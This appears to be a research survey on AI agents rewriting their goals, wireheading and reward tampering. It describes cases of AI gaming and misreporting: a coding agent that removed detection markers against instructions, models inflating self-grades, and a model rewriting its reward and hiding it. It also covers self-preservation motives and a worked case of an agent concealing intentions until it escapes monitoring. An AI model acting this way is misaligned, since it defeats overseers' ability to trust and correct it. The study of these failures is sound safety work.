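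Even then, survival is only a means to a higher total utility. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, a wiki entry last updated in 2020, describes an agent that can get a larger reward than it could any other way if it makes itself unable to act again except by some default action. A utility maximiser would accept. When utilities cannot exceed 1, no such offer can beat keeping the utility function "return 1" forever, but an offer could equal it if the frozen agent's later steps still scored 1.

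*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) contrasts this familiar worry, in which staying on is a means to most goals, with a case in which the agent treats staying on as an end in itself. In that case, people want the agent to shut down, but it mistakenly values progress towards shutdown for its own sake. It may then stay on to keep collecting reward for that progress. A hedonistic agent that has rewritten itself fits the familiar worry better. It may behave as if it cared only about surviving, but it would stop protecting itself if its score no longer depended on survival.

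A survival motive also leaves open how the agent would act. According to The Conversation, an advanced reward-seeking agent would want to use all available energy to secure a fortress around the camera that delivers its reward, leaving none for humans. The article assumes the agent can gain that much power and that sufficiently advanced agents would beat humans in a direct contest. The rewritten chess player gives this argument some support, because it never comes to prefer spending its effort on something else. But for an agent that might lose the contest, starting one could be the riskier choice. Ring and Orseau mention hiding, negotiating and eliminating threats as ways for an agent to reach a safe state. They also argue that a survival agent will stop exploring in some environments, because trying an action that once got its code deleted is too dangerous.

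A learning agent might protect itself too little. Martin and colleagues prove that each time AIXI survives a real danger, it becomes more confident that its environment is safe. Only its own death could be evidence against this, and it can't learn from that. No computer can run AIXI, so this only hints at what real systems would do.

### A motive that comes before the rewrite

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* extends the survival argument to an AI that hasn't tampered with anything yet. If the AI expects to gain control of its reward later, it has a reason to keep running until then and to hide its intentions, since humans who discovered them could switch it off. On this account, it would wait until it had a workable plan for taking control, and in the meantime it might earn its ordinary rewards only to avoid suspicion.

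Waiting to rewrite could be attractive to the chess player. Suppose engineers have a 20% chance per step of catching a rewritten agent. Rewriting now is worth about 3.6 to the agent, which is less than the 5 it gets from keeping its goal. But if it could play well for ten steps, escape the monitoring and then rewrite, its future would be worth about 6.7. Monitoring that deters an immediate rewrite can therefore make concealment the best plan, if the agent expects to escape the monitoring soon enough.

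For the chess player, the prospect of a later rewrite strengthens an existing motive to avoid shutdown. If it scores shutdown as zero, it already has 5 points to lose, and the prospect raises this to 6.7. According to the paper, the mere possibility of future tampering would create a strong goal of self-preservation, but that possibility creates the goal only if the agent's current goal gives it no reason to avoid shutdown. For example, an agent that earned 0 per step but expected to install "return 1" in ten steps would have about 3.5 points to lose.

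An agent's motive to rewrite itself also grows with its patience. For the chess player, a chance to rewrite itself 100 steps from now adds only about 0.0001 to the value of its future. With a discount factor of 0.999, the same chance adds about 452 to a future otherwise worth 500. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* assumes an extremely patient agent, whose training maximises the sum of rewards "from now to the end of times". The 2019 paper on reward tampering assumes that each run of the agent ends after a finite number of steps, which can be very large. An agent that counted only the rewards within its run would have less and less reason to protect itself as the end approached.

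## How goal rewriting compares with wireheading

AI researchers use the word "wireheading" for agents that raise their own score by interfering with whatever produces it. The word comes from experiments on rats, as *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) notes. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would work tirelessly to send an electric current through a wire in their brains. Rats choose this reward even over food and water, according to *Dopamine and Beyond*.

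A chess agent can get the maximum score without playing good chess by replacing its utility function with "return 1". It can also leave the function alone and falsify the observations that the function scores. A design that prevents one of these can leave the other open.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau studied false observations with an imaginary device, the delusion box. It sits between the agent and the rest of the environment, and the agent decides what it does to the observations that pass through. Each action is a pair,

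$$a_t = (d_t,\; a^e_t),$$

where $a^e_t$ is the ordinary action and $d_t$ is a small program for the box. The environment produces an observation $o^e_t$, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives $d_t(o^e_t)$. At first the program passes everything through unchanged. A chess agent with such a box could play Knight F3 and, in the same step, have the box change its reward from 0 to 1.

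Like the wireheading model, the 2016 self-modification model splits each action into two parts. Its choice of $u_{t+1}$ changes how the agent scores its history, whereas the choice of $d_t$ in the wireheading model changes what enters the history.

Ring and Orseau asked which of four agents would use the box. All four plan the same way, but they differ in what gives them utility and how they weight later steps.

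The reinforcement-learning agent gets its utility from the reward in its latest observation, so it can set the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Whether it does so depends on how confident it is that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to this, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step, even if the attempt earns nothing in a world without a box. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if a world without a box would pay the full reward of 1. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

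$$P > P\bar r + (1-P), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that expects 0.5 per step from honest play uses the box once it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. At 0.9 per step it may need to be about 91% sure, and at 0.1 only about 53%. Hibbard notes that the agent can raise $P$ as close to 1 as it likes by exploring.

The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 once, at the step when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value. It uses the box to show itself the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. If three observations are enough and reaching the goal without the box takes ten actions, the box is worth trying if $P$ exceeds $2^{3-10}$, which is less than 1%.

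The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It sets the box to produce something predictable, such as a blank screen, because real observations might surprise it.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the delusion box. Its utility is $-\rho(h)$, the negative of the probability it originally gave to its history, so it does best when it observes things it thought unlikely. Such observations rule out the most hypotheses about its environment. The agent can learn very little from a sequence it made for the box to show. At most, it can rule out every environment that has no delusion box. To find out which of the remaining environments it is in, it needs observations that the box hasn't altered.

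Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than rigorous theorems and proofs. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers an idealised version that already knows the true environment when it plans, and they expect a learning version to behave similarly. They claim only that the agent won't use the box *consistently*, so it may still experiment with it occasionally. Hibbard objects that the agent's utility function is too specialised to solve the general problem. A designer who wants an agent to play good chess or clean floors can't get that by building one whose only goal is to learn.

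Among the agents that use the box, the reinforcement-learning agent only has to falsify the reward, so it keeps an accurate view of everything else. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer observe the world.

None of these agents changes its utility function, so a safeguard against goal rewriting would not stop them from using the delusion box. Ring and Orseau make this point about the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. They argue that the machine would still use the box.

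*AIXIjs* (2017), a set of browser demonstrations of general reinforcement learning, includes a simple working example of wireheading. An agent moves around a grid in which one square lets it alter its own sensors. Once it does, every observation contains the largest reward that JavaScript can reliably represent, roughly $10^{16}$. The agent has an incentive to do this because no reward it could earn by the rules comes close.

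### What counts as wireheading

In their 2016 paper on self-modification, Everitt and colleagues use "wireheading" only for an agent that subverts the evidence or reward coming from its environment. They call the chess agent's "return 1" a hedonistic self-modification and treat it as a related but separate problem. In the companion paper *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016), a chess agent instead modifies its sensors so that they always report the maximum reward, while its goal of maximising reward stays the same.

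Other researchers define wireheading differently. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, applies the term to agents that tamper with their "reward implementations" and assign themselves high reward "by fiat". Its example is a board-game agent that tampers with the sensor that counts the score, though the wording suggests a change to the reward function. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) quotes this definition and extends the term to changes in what a system's user prefers.

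*Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, reverses the 2016 usage. It defines wireheading as rewriting the source code of the reward function and treats manipulating the function's inputs as a separate kind of tampering. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) includes both by defining wireheading as interfering with how rewards "are computed or observed", though it also describes wireheading as tampering with the observation channel. It treats wireheading as a special case of reward hacking, the broader term for exploiting loopholes in a reward function. It argues that better-specified rewards are the remedy for ordinary reward hacking, but that wireheading calls for systems that cannot gain control of their reward signals.

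A claim that some design "prevents wireheading" can therefore mean different things, partly because the same physical act can count as either subverting a reward signal or rewriting a goal, depending on where we draw the boundary between the agent and its environment. Suppose a separate computer calculates the chess agent's rewards, and the agent reprograms it to send 1 at every step. If the agent's utility function is "the latest reward", the agent has subverted an outside signal and left its utility function intact. But if we regard the program on the other computer as the agent's goal, the agent has rewritten its goal.

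### Two kinds of reward tampering

The 2021 version of the paper on reward tampering, by Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, largely avoids this dispute. It sorts cases by the part of the reward process that the agent interferes with. That process usually includes a program that turns information about the world into a number (the implemented reward function) and some means of collecting the information. Users may also be able to update the program.

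Reward-function tampering means improperly influencing the program that implements the reward function. Designers assume that certain conditions will hold, and that under those conditions the program will match the intended reward function, at least eventually. An agent tampers with the program if it influences it by making one of those conditions fail. It can do this by editing the source code or by distorting the human feedback that trains the program. The paper's partly real example is a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent might be able to use the bug to set its own score.

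Reward-input tampering leaves the program unchanged but feeds it false information. For example, a hypothetical self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. Some changes to the input are harmless, such as those caused by a robot turning its head, so Everitt and colleagues count a change as tampering only when the agent pushes the relationship between its observations and the relevant facts outside the range its designers intended. Taping a picture over a camera qualifies because the camera, though still working, no longer provides the reward function with information about the room.

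Under this division, installing "return 1" is reward-function tampering if we treat the utility function as the reward function. The delusion box is a device for reward-input tampering. Both terms are still used, for example in *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025).

### The same sum in reinforcement learning

The match between goal rewriting and reward-function tampering is visible in the algebra. With $\Theta_k$ again standing for the reward program's settings at time $k$, a standard reinforcement learning agent at time $t$, in a run that ends at step $m$, maximises the expected value of

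$$\sum_{k=t+1}^{m} R(S_k;\, \Theta_k),$$

while a hedonistic agent maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_{1:k}).$$

In both sums, the function in force after an action scores what the action led to, though the two models number their steps slightly differently. In the 2016 model, the agent acts at step $t$, receives an observation and scores it with $u_{t+1}$, the function it has just installed. In the reinforcement learning model, the action at time $t$ leads to the state $S_{t+1}$ and can change the settings to $\Theta_{t+1}$, which are used to score that state.

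The reinforcement learning version weights a finite number of steps equally instead of discounting an infinite series. Tampering also happens through ordinary actions in the environment. The 2016 agent can install any available function at any step without giving anything up, whereas this agent may have to travel somewhere first, and the user can change the settings too. The simple proof of Theorem 14 therefore doesn't fully apply. If some reachable settings gave the maximum reward in every state, having them in force at every step would be optimal, but the agent might lose some reward before it could put them in place.

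Everitt and colleagues analyse this incentive with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what can affect what. One path runs from the agent's action through the state of the world to the reward. Designers want the agent to use this path, because people benefit from the state of the world. Another path runs from the action through the settings $\Theta$ to the reward. A path shows that an influence is possible but not that the agent would gain from using it, which is why Everitt and colleagues use "may" in their general claim about tampering.

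### Rocks and diamonds

The grid of rocks and diamonds, which came up earlier, shows a case where tampering does pay. At each step, the agent's reward is

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \times (\text{rocks in the goal area}).$$

The run starts with the wrong goal, in which rocks are worth $+1$ and diamonds $-1$. Visiting the user's square corrects both settings, and the agent can also flip either setting by stepping on that setting's square.

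Under the designers' conditions, the agent must not walk around the user or step on the squares that hold the settings. Avoiding correction therefore counts as tampering just as much as flipping a setting does.

In the paper's drawing, the grid contains one diamond and two rocks. If the goal area has room for all three, the best reward per step under each combination of settings is as follows:

| Diamond setting | Rock setting | Best contents of the goal area | Reward per step |
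|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1 (at the start) | Both rocks | 2 |
| +1 | −1 (as intended) | The diamond | 1 |
| +1 | +1 | Everything | 3 |
| −1 | −1 | Nothing | 0 |

Visiting the user would lower the best attainable reward per step from 2 to 1, so the agent has a reason to stay away. Flipping the diamond setting raises that reward to 3, so the optimal standard agent ends up with both values at $+1$. It only has to step on the diamond setting's square once, as long as it never passes through the user's square afterwards. In a very short run, the detour might lose more reward than it gains, but in a long one the extra point per step makes up for the loss.

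DeepMind's blog post *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* shows the attraction of an easier goal more directly in an earlier version of the puzzle. The agent can push a "reward-word" that determines which objects earn reward. The user wants diamonds, but the grid contains more rocks, so the most rewarding plan is to push the word so that rocks earn reward, then collect them.

Nothing in the formula for $R_t$ makes any of this cheating. The same grid could be a video game in which stepping on a switch makes rocks valuable, and a player who used the switch would be playing well. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that reward-function tampering can't be identified in a standard model of this kind. To identify it, we first have to interpret some part of the environment as the reward function and say which changes to it the designers meant to allow.

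### Keeping the goal and falsifying the board

An agent that doesn't want to change its utility function might still wirehead. In a footnote to their 2016 paper, Everitt and colleagues point out that their reassuring theorem covers only changes to the utility function. It leaves open whether the agent will modify the chessboard program to give high reward even when the agent isn't winning.

The earlier figures for the chess player show how large this gap is. Good play earns 0.5 per step, arbitrary play earns 0.1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Suppose that the agent can also make the chessboard program send a reward of 1 at every step, and that it plays arbitrarily after either kind of cheating:

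| Plan | Hedonistic value | Value by the original utility function | Value of the chess actually played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the goal and play well | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Install "return 1" | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Keep the goal and falsify the rewards | 10 | 10 | 1 |

A hedonistic agent is indifferent between rewriting its utility function to "return 1" and falsifying its rewards. An agent that judges the future by its original utility function rejects the rewrite, which would leave it with only 1 point, but it prefers falsified rewards to honest play. Its utility function is the latest reward, so false rewards satisfy it completely.

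The 2016 paper's performance measure doesn't detect this either. It adds up the agent's original utility, so the plan with falsified rewards also scores 10. The paper's assumption that $u_1$ captures what the designers want fails here, because the designers wanted wins but wrote down "reward".

Everitt and Hutter describe a judge who looks at the state of the world $s$ and issues an inner reward $\check r$. The agent sees only $r = d_s(\check r)$, where $d_s$ stands for whatever the agent has done to the signal. An agent that maximises $r$ gains by choosing a state in which $d_s$ always returns 1. An agent that maximises a utility function of the state gains nothing from this, because $r$ doesn't appear in its calculation. Everitt and Hutter compare this to Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that offers perfectly pleasant delusions to anyone who plugs in. Of the two agents,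 only the reward maximiser would plug in.

A remedy for goal rewriting does not necessarily solve the problem of false inputs. An agent that uses current-reward-function optimisation runs its present reward program on imagined futures, so it gains nothing by replacing the program later. But if it imagines a future in which a picture covers the camera, the present program receives the picture and returns a high score. To correct for this, the agent would need a reliable way to look up what the camera *ought* to show in any state of the world, which Everitt and colleagues note is much harder than running a program on a string of bits.

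Unlike goal rewriting, feeding false inputs to the reward function can deprive the agent of information it may need. If the agent and its reward function share one camera, covering the lens blocks the agent's view too. With separate cameras, the agent can falsify the reward function's input and still see clearly, so it has a stronger incentive to tamper.

### Rewards that depend on the whole history

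A reward function that depends only on the latest observation is easy to exploit. A history-based reward function also depends on the agent's past actions, so it could give no reward when those actions look suspicious, like the utility function that gives 0 to any history in which a thermostat used a match to heat its thermometer.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate them with a second version of the grid. The agent now sees only four squares, above and to the right of it, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Stepping on one special square adds a fake diamond to its view, and stepping on another adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, like pictures taped to a camera lens, and trying to add a fifth removes them all. A standard agent does best by filling all four squares with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

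A history-based reward function can stop this. In the paper's example, the function rewards the agent only for following one exact route, up one square and then right until it stops, which collects the real diamond. More generally, if a fixed policy reliably performs a task, there is a reward function that rewards the agent only while its history matches that policy.

This shows that a suitable function exists, but a designer who could write it would already know what the agent should do at every step and could program that policy directly. A useful reward function would detect when the task is complete and leave the agent to find an efficient way to complete it. Such a function is difficult to write when the agent can influence the evidence of completion.

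History-based rewards also don't solve reward-function tampering in general. If the agent falsifies an input, the original function is still in force and can withhold reward based on what the history shows. But once the agent replaces the function, the new one determines the reward, and the original is "unable to 'punish'" the agent. In the reinforcement learning model, the new settings apply to the first state after the change, so the original function never scores a state that follows the replacement. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* likewise observes that designers cannot control the reward once a model has replaced the reward function.

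Any deterrent therefore has to act before the agent replaces its utility function. In the first grid, for example, a history-based function could withhold reward as the agent walked towards the square that holds a setting. But the agent would lose reward for only a few steps, and a patient agent will accept that in exchange for a long run of better ones.

### Rewards based on what the agent believes

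Hibbard suggested a different remedy for false inputs, in which an agent first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and then calculates utility from the model. Everitt and colleagues call this approach belief-based rewards. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness by that belief. If he watches a film, his eyes and ears receive false information about the world, but he knows it's a film and doesn't change his mind about the dogs.

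One of his two worked examples is like a game with a coin. Someone tosses the coin every four steps and otherwise leaves it on the table. At each step, the agent predicts which face will be up at the next step. If it watches the coin, it is always right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, for an average accuracy of 0.875. The agent can also use a delusion box to make the coin appear to show either face.

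Hibbard's agent gets utility when its call matches the actual coin, as represented in its model. It leaves the box off because, with the box on, it would lose track of the coin and be right only half the time, lowering its average from 0.875 to 0.5. This calculation works only because the model includes the agent's actions, which lets the agent foresee that the box would make its later beliefs less accurate. If utility depended instead on whether the call matched the face that the agent *observed*, the agent could make the box show whatever it had just called and score 1 every time.

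The second version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid works in a similar way. The agent sees accurately at first, and it can always clear its view by trying to add a fifth fake. A model trained to predict future observations predicts better if it tracks the real diamonds, because they will reappear when the fakes are gone. A reward function computed from this model can ignore the fakes.

Hibbard states several limits of the approach. He supports it with two examples and does not prove that it works for a broad class of agents. The protection also depends on the agent needing to keep observing the world. In a fully deterministic world, an agent that has learned an accurate model can predict everything without further observations, so it loses nothing by using the box. Designers also have to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model. If the goal is "John Smith is healthy", the agent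 must later find something in its model that corresponds to John Smith and to his health. If it finds no match, it fails or keeps searching.

Finding the right part of a model may be especially hard in a neural network, because its internal states are difficult for people to interpret. Everitt and Hutter raise this as a main drawback of agents that score the state of the world. Everitt and colleagues add that the agent may be able to earn reward by entering belief states that the reward function misinterprets. The agent's beliefs also can't contain more information than its history, so this approach can't handle a task whose progress never shows up in the observations.

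Belief-based rewards also give the agent a new reason to protect its current model. Suppose one model represents 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), while a later model lists them in the opposite order, so the same belief becomes (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would then favour the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. An agent that foresees this may try to prevent such changes, even by resisting further training.

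The reward function that computes reward from the agent's beliefs is a program the agent might still change. If the agent scores each future step by the version it will have at that step, it can keep perfectly accurate beliefs about the chessboard and install a function that assigns a reward of 1 to all of those beliefs.

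## What experiments with real systems show

Theorem 14 describes an agent that can install any utility function and that plans by comparing hedonistic values. The systems researchers have tested are more limited. Many can change only the information that reaches their scorer, or some of the code around it. Most also do little planning about their future scores, and a training algorithm or selection procedure instead compares results and keeps whatever scored well. The experiments can show whether this process produces the outcome the theorem predicts, but they provide less evidence about whether a system would choose that outcome by planning ahead.

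### Language models that set their own reward

The experiment closest to the theorem is in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, by David Africa and Hans Ting. They first work out when an agent gains by controlling its reward signal. In their model, the implemented reward depends only on the agent's observation, and a task-focused action can affect the observation only by changing the state of the world.

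Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that one action, $a_w$, brings an expected reward of 1 in every state and is always available. Suppose also that no task-focused action $a$ brings an expected reward above some limit $r_{\text{task}}$, which is less than 1. Then

$$Q^*(s, a_w) - Q^*(s, a) \ge 1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0.$$

As in the proof of Theorem 14, taking $a_w$ forever reaches the highest possible total. A task-focused action immediately loses at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$, and no later reward can make up for the loss. Unlike Theorem 14, this result rules out ties, because it assumes that task-focused actions always earn less than the maximum reward.

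In the version for language models, each action is a pair $(y, g)$, where $y$ is an answer and $g$ is the grade from 0 to 1 that the model gives it. The reward is $g$. This scoring rule and the model's goal stay the same throughout. The model can falsify only the grade, which is tampering with the scorer's input.

Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. They compared three conditions:

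- In Control, the model only answers, and an external measure of accuracy sets the reward.
- In Honest, the model also grades its answer, but the reward ignores the grade.
- In Selfgrade, the model's grade is the reward.

Honest and Selfgrade use the same prompts, so a difference between them should come from the link between grade and reward.

Each model trained for 500 rounds on 100 recurring examples. After each round, a standard algorithm called REINFORCE adjusted the model's trainable parameters, $\theta$. For a prompt $x$, the adjustment in the two conditions with grades has the form

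$$\Delta\theta \propto (r - b)\,\nabla_\theta\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(g \mid x, y)\right],$$

where $r$ is the reward and $b$ is a running average of earlier rewards. A reward above the average makes both the answer and the grade more likely in future, and a reward below it makes them less likely.

When Llama summarised articles in the Selfgrade condition, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. Both were about 0.20 in Control. Across the experiment, grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 in Selfgrade and 0.55 in Honest. The gap for film reviews was only about 0.20 in Selfgrade. In Honest, the gap was close to zero or negative for both reviews and arithmetic.

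Linking the grade to the reward therefore accounts for about 0.37 of the 0.92 on summaries. Africa and Ting attribute the other 0.55 to overconfidence that the models show even without an incentive. Some of the 0.55 may come from their use of ROUGE, which scores a summary by how much its words overlap with those of a reference summary. A good summary in different words can get a low ROUGE score, so a model that gives it 0.7 isn't necessarily overconfident.

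The formal result predicts high grades but not bad answers. A careful summary with a grade of 1 gets the same reward as nonsense with a grade of 1, just as the rewritten chess player could play well or badly for the same hedonistic value. The training rule may explain why accuracy fell anyway. In Selfgrade, $r$ is $g$, so a poor answer that happens to come with a high grade becomes more likely. Once nearly every grade is close to 1, $r - b$ is close to zero, so training does little to push the answers back towards the task.

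Mistral still got about 75% of its sums right in Selfgrade while inflating its grades. One explanation is that it could already do single-digit arithmetic and training didn't disturb the skill much. Africa and Ting suggest a more complex explanation, that capable models may treat task success and grade inflation as additive sources of reward, but a correct answer by itself earns no reward in this condition.

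The experiment confirms that ordinary training can find a shortcut to full reward when the shortcut is as simple as writing a higher number. It covers only two modest-sized models. The paper also warns that a more capable model might inflate its self-grades even if they don't affect its reward, because it expects people to use them when deciding whether to deploy it.

### A coding agent that disabled a check

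A Gödel machine needs a proof before each rewrite. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced that proof with a test. Their system keeps an archive of coding agents, all built around language models that never change. At each iteration, it picks an agent, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent studies its own test logs and rewrites part of its code, and the system tests the new version on programming problems. Over 80 iterations, the best agent's success rate on one benchmark rose from 20% to 50%. The agents could not edit the procedure that maintains the archive and picks parents.

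In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a fault in which the language model sometimes wrote out a made-up command and result, such as a report that all tests had passed, without running anything. To detect this, the agent's code placed special markers in the log whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Variants could score up to 2 for avoiding imitation and using real tools.

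One variant scored 1.67 by reducing the fault. Another scored 2.0 after only two rewrites but still had the fault. It had removed the markers from its logging code, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the detector no longer worked. This changed the scorer's input but not the variant's assigned goal or the scoring function.

The variant made this change even though Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring function from it. They found such gaming more often when they left the function visible. Hiding a scorer can reduce gaming, but an agent that writes the logs can still game the scorer.

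It is unclear whether this was a deliberate evasion. The new code still recorded each tool's name, input and result, and a comment in it described the edit as a move to a structured format, which is also how a programmer might describe an innocent tidy-up. The selection procedure favours a variant with a high score whatever the reason for the edit.

### Tampering in self-improving agents

An earlier experiment by Anthropic, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024), tested whether a model would edit its scoring rule. The researchers trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, beginning with flattery. They then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. It rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also altered tests in a way that hid the change. Researchers have since looked for tampering in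 systems without this training.

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) examines public records from five systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, for changes to the "harness", the code that runs an agent, scores it and records the results. In the paper's opening illustration, two lines in a mostly harmless update overwrite the recorded accuracy with 1.0, much like replacing a utility function with "return 1".

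A language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, did the auditing:

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Average findings still present in the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | unknown |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

In HyperAgents, 59% of the findings concerned code that turns results into scores. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the largest share concerned code that records results. Some changes from the first ten iterations of these two systems were still in the final agent after 80 to 100 iterations, so a selection procedure can preserve an early fault for many iterations.

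Wang and colleagues count an edit as tampering if it breaks any of seven conditions, such as that a record must match the event it describes, whether or not the edit raised the score. These percentages therefore don't measure deliberate cheating. When the researchers tested the auditor by planting edits of known type in real updates, it located 74.9% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. If an update had ten harmless edits and each carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 48%. The audit is a good reason to inspect such systems, but its exact figures deserve little weight.

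### Keeping the scorer out of reach

One response is to put the scorer where the agent cannot edit it. Ganesan (2026) did this in *Infinity Machine* with a research agent that proposes solutions to scientific problems and can also propose changes to its own prompts and tools. A protected program holds the scorers and decides which changes to accept.

The agents still gamed lenient scorers four times. In one case, the task was to build a neural network that could add ten-digit numbers with as few parameters as possible. An agent claimed to need only one parameter, because it had moved four others into the surrounding program as constants. It exploited a scoring rule that was too easy to satisfy, without changing the rule, the goal or the scorer's access to the facts. Of 39 runs that beat their starting solution, eight owed their gain wholly or partly to flaws in scorers that Ganesan later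 fixed.

The protection against self-modification got little testing. The system graded only one change to itself, and rejected it because it doubled the cost. Ganesan saw no attempt to escape or read hidden scores, but did not search the records systematically for one.

A scorer can also improve without becoming more lenient. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), coding agents evolve alongside an automated reviewer that helps to score them. A new reviewer replaces the old one only if it does better on a fixed set of examples with known verdicts, so a reviewer that approved everything would fail. After a replacement, the system also discards the scores that depended on the old reviewer. The hedonistic agent has no such outside standard, because it evaluates the new utility function using only that function.

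If the system can estimate each reviewer's accuracy on the fixed examples to within $\eta$, a replacement can be at most $2\eta$ less accurate on them than the old reviewer. The guarantee covers only those examples, so a reviewer could still be too lenient with work unlike them. Iacob and colleagues therefore also rewarded new reviewers for rejecting outputs that an earlier reviewer had accepted.

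In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) removed task scores from the improvement loop. Their system writes seven variants of an agent, compares their code, and combines compatible changes into a successor. The successor must then pass basic checks to confirm that it runs. The prompts forbid edits to tests and evaluation code. The Darwin Gödel Machine variant had ignored a similar instruction, but here such an edit wouldn't help a variant get selected, because the system doesn't use task scores to choose.

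Working without scores reduced performance only slightly. With one language model, the agent without scores raised its success rate on the main benchmark from 60.0% to 85.6%, compared with 86.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. On a second benchmark, which neither system had used for improvement, both started at 64.0%. The agent without scores rose to 73.3%, while the Darwin Gödel Machine fell slightly to 63.3%. This suggests that selecting by score can favour improvements that apply only to the test, even without any tampering.

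*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers automatic gates that must always accept or reject a proposed update. If proposals can depend on the gate's decision, every such gate must sometimes accept a change that isn't an improvement or reject one that is. Roughly, one can construct an update that computes the gate's verdict on it, then performs badly if the verdict is "accept" and well if it is "reject". The result doesn't show that such failures are common. A formal proof checker doesn't remove the problem if the agent can edit what the checker checks. *L3M* (2026) notes that an agent could weaken a theorem's statement or add an assumption, and so pass by "moving the target rather than improving the system".

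Self-modification can also do harm when the scorer isn't involved. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) let personal assistants rewrite their instructions, memory procedures or tools in response to ordinary feedback. The changed assistants usually completed more tasks, but some failed safety tests that unchanged copies passed, for example by disclosing access information that a task didn't require. In the 2016 model's terms, this is closer to rewriting the policy than the utility function. The researchers searched for tasks that would expose such failures, so the results don't show how common they are.

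### Whether training produces a reward seeker

In all these cases, training, selection or instructions already favoured a high score. Researchers disagree about whether a system trained on honest rewards would try to take control of those rewards once it could.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would interfere with its reward. They imagine a box that displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera that reads the number and sends it to the agent as reward. The agent's experience fits both the hypothesis that its reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that its reward is the number the camera sees. It can test them by holding a different number in front of the camera. Once it learns that its reward depends on what the camera sees, an agent that plans to maximise reward has a reason to control what the camera sees.

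The conclusion depends on several assumptions. The agent must think of both hypotheses, have no strong bias towards the first, plan rationally under uncertainty and lose little by running the test. It must also have some way to intervene and be able to overcome people who try to stop it.

*Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (Turner, 2022) questions whether training by reward produces an agent that plans to maximise reward. In the REINFORCE formula above, reward is only a multiplier. It strengthens whatever computation led to the action, and that computation need not represent reward. A chess network rewarded for winning might learn to look for strong attacks. It could predict that editing the reward program would bring more reward and still have no tendency to do so, because training had never strengthened that tendency.

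The self-grading experiment doesn't show whether the models learned to seek reward or training simply strengthened the habit of writing high grades. The 2024 Anthropic study gives slightly more support to a general tendency to seek reward, since the model carried its gaming over to an opportunity it had not met in training. But it did so in only about 0.14% of trials, after practice with related tricks.

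A more informative experiment would train a model in the Honest condition, stop training, and then tell it that its grades now determine its reward. A model that seeks reward and believes the message should raise its grades at once, while a model with only trained habits should go on grading as before. The researchers would also need to tell some copies that *lower* grades now earn more reward, to make sure the models were responding to the reward and not just to the mention of grades.

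Cohen and colleagues' view would also gain support if an agent, without being trained to, gave up some reward to find out which signal controlled the reward, as in the test with the camera. Turner's view would gain support if capable systems showed that they understood an easy and safe way to control their reward but kept doing the task instead. If a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B didn't tamper with its reward, that would be only weak evidence against Cohen and colleagues, whose argument concerns much more advanced agents.

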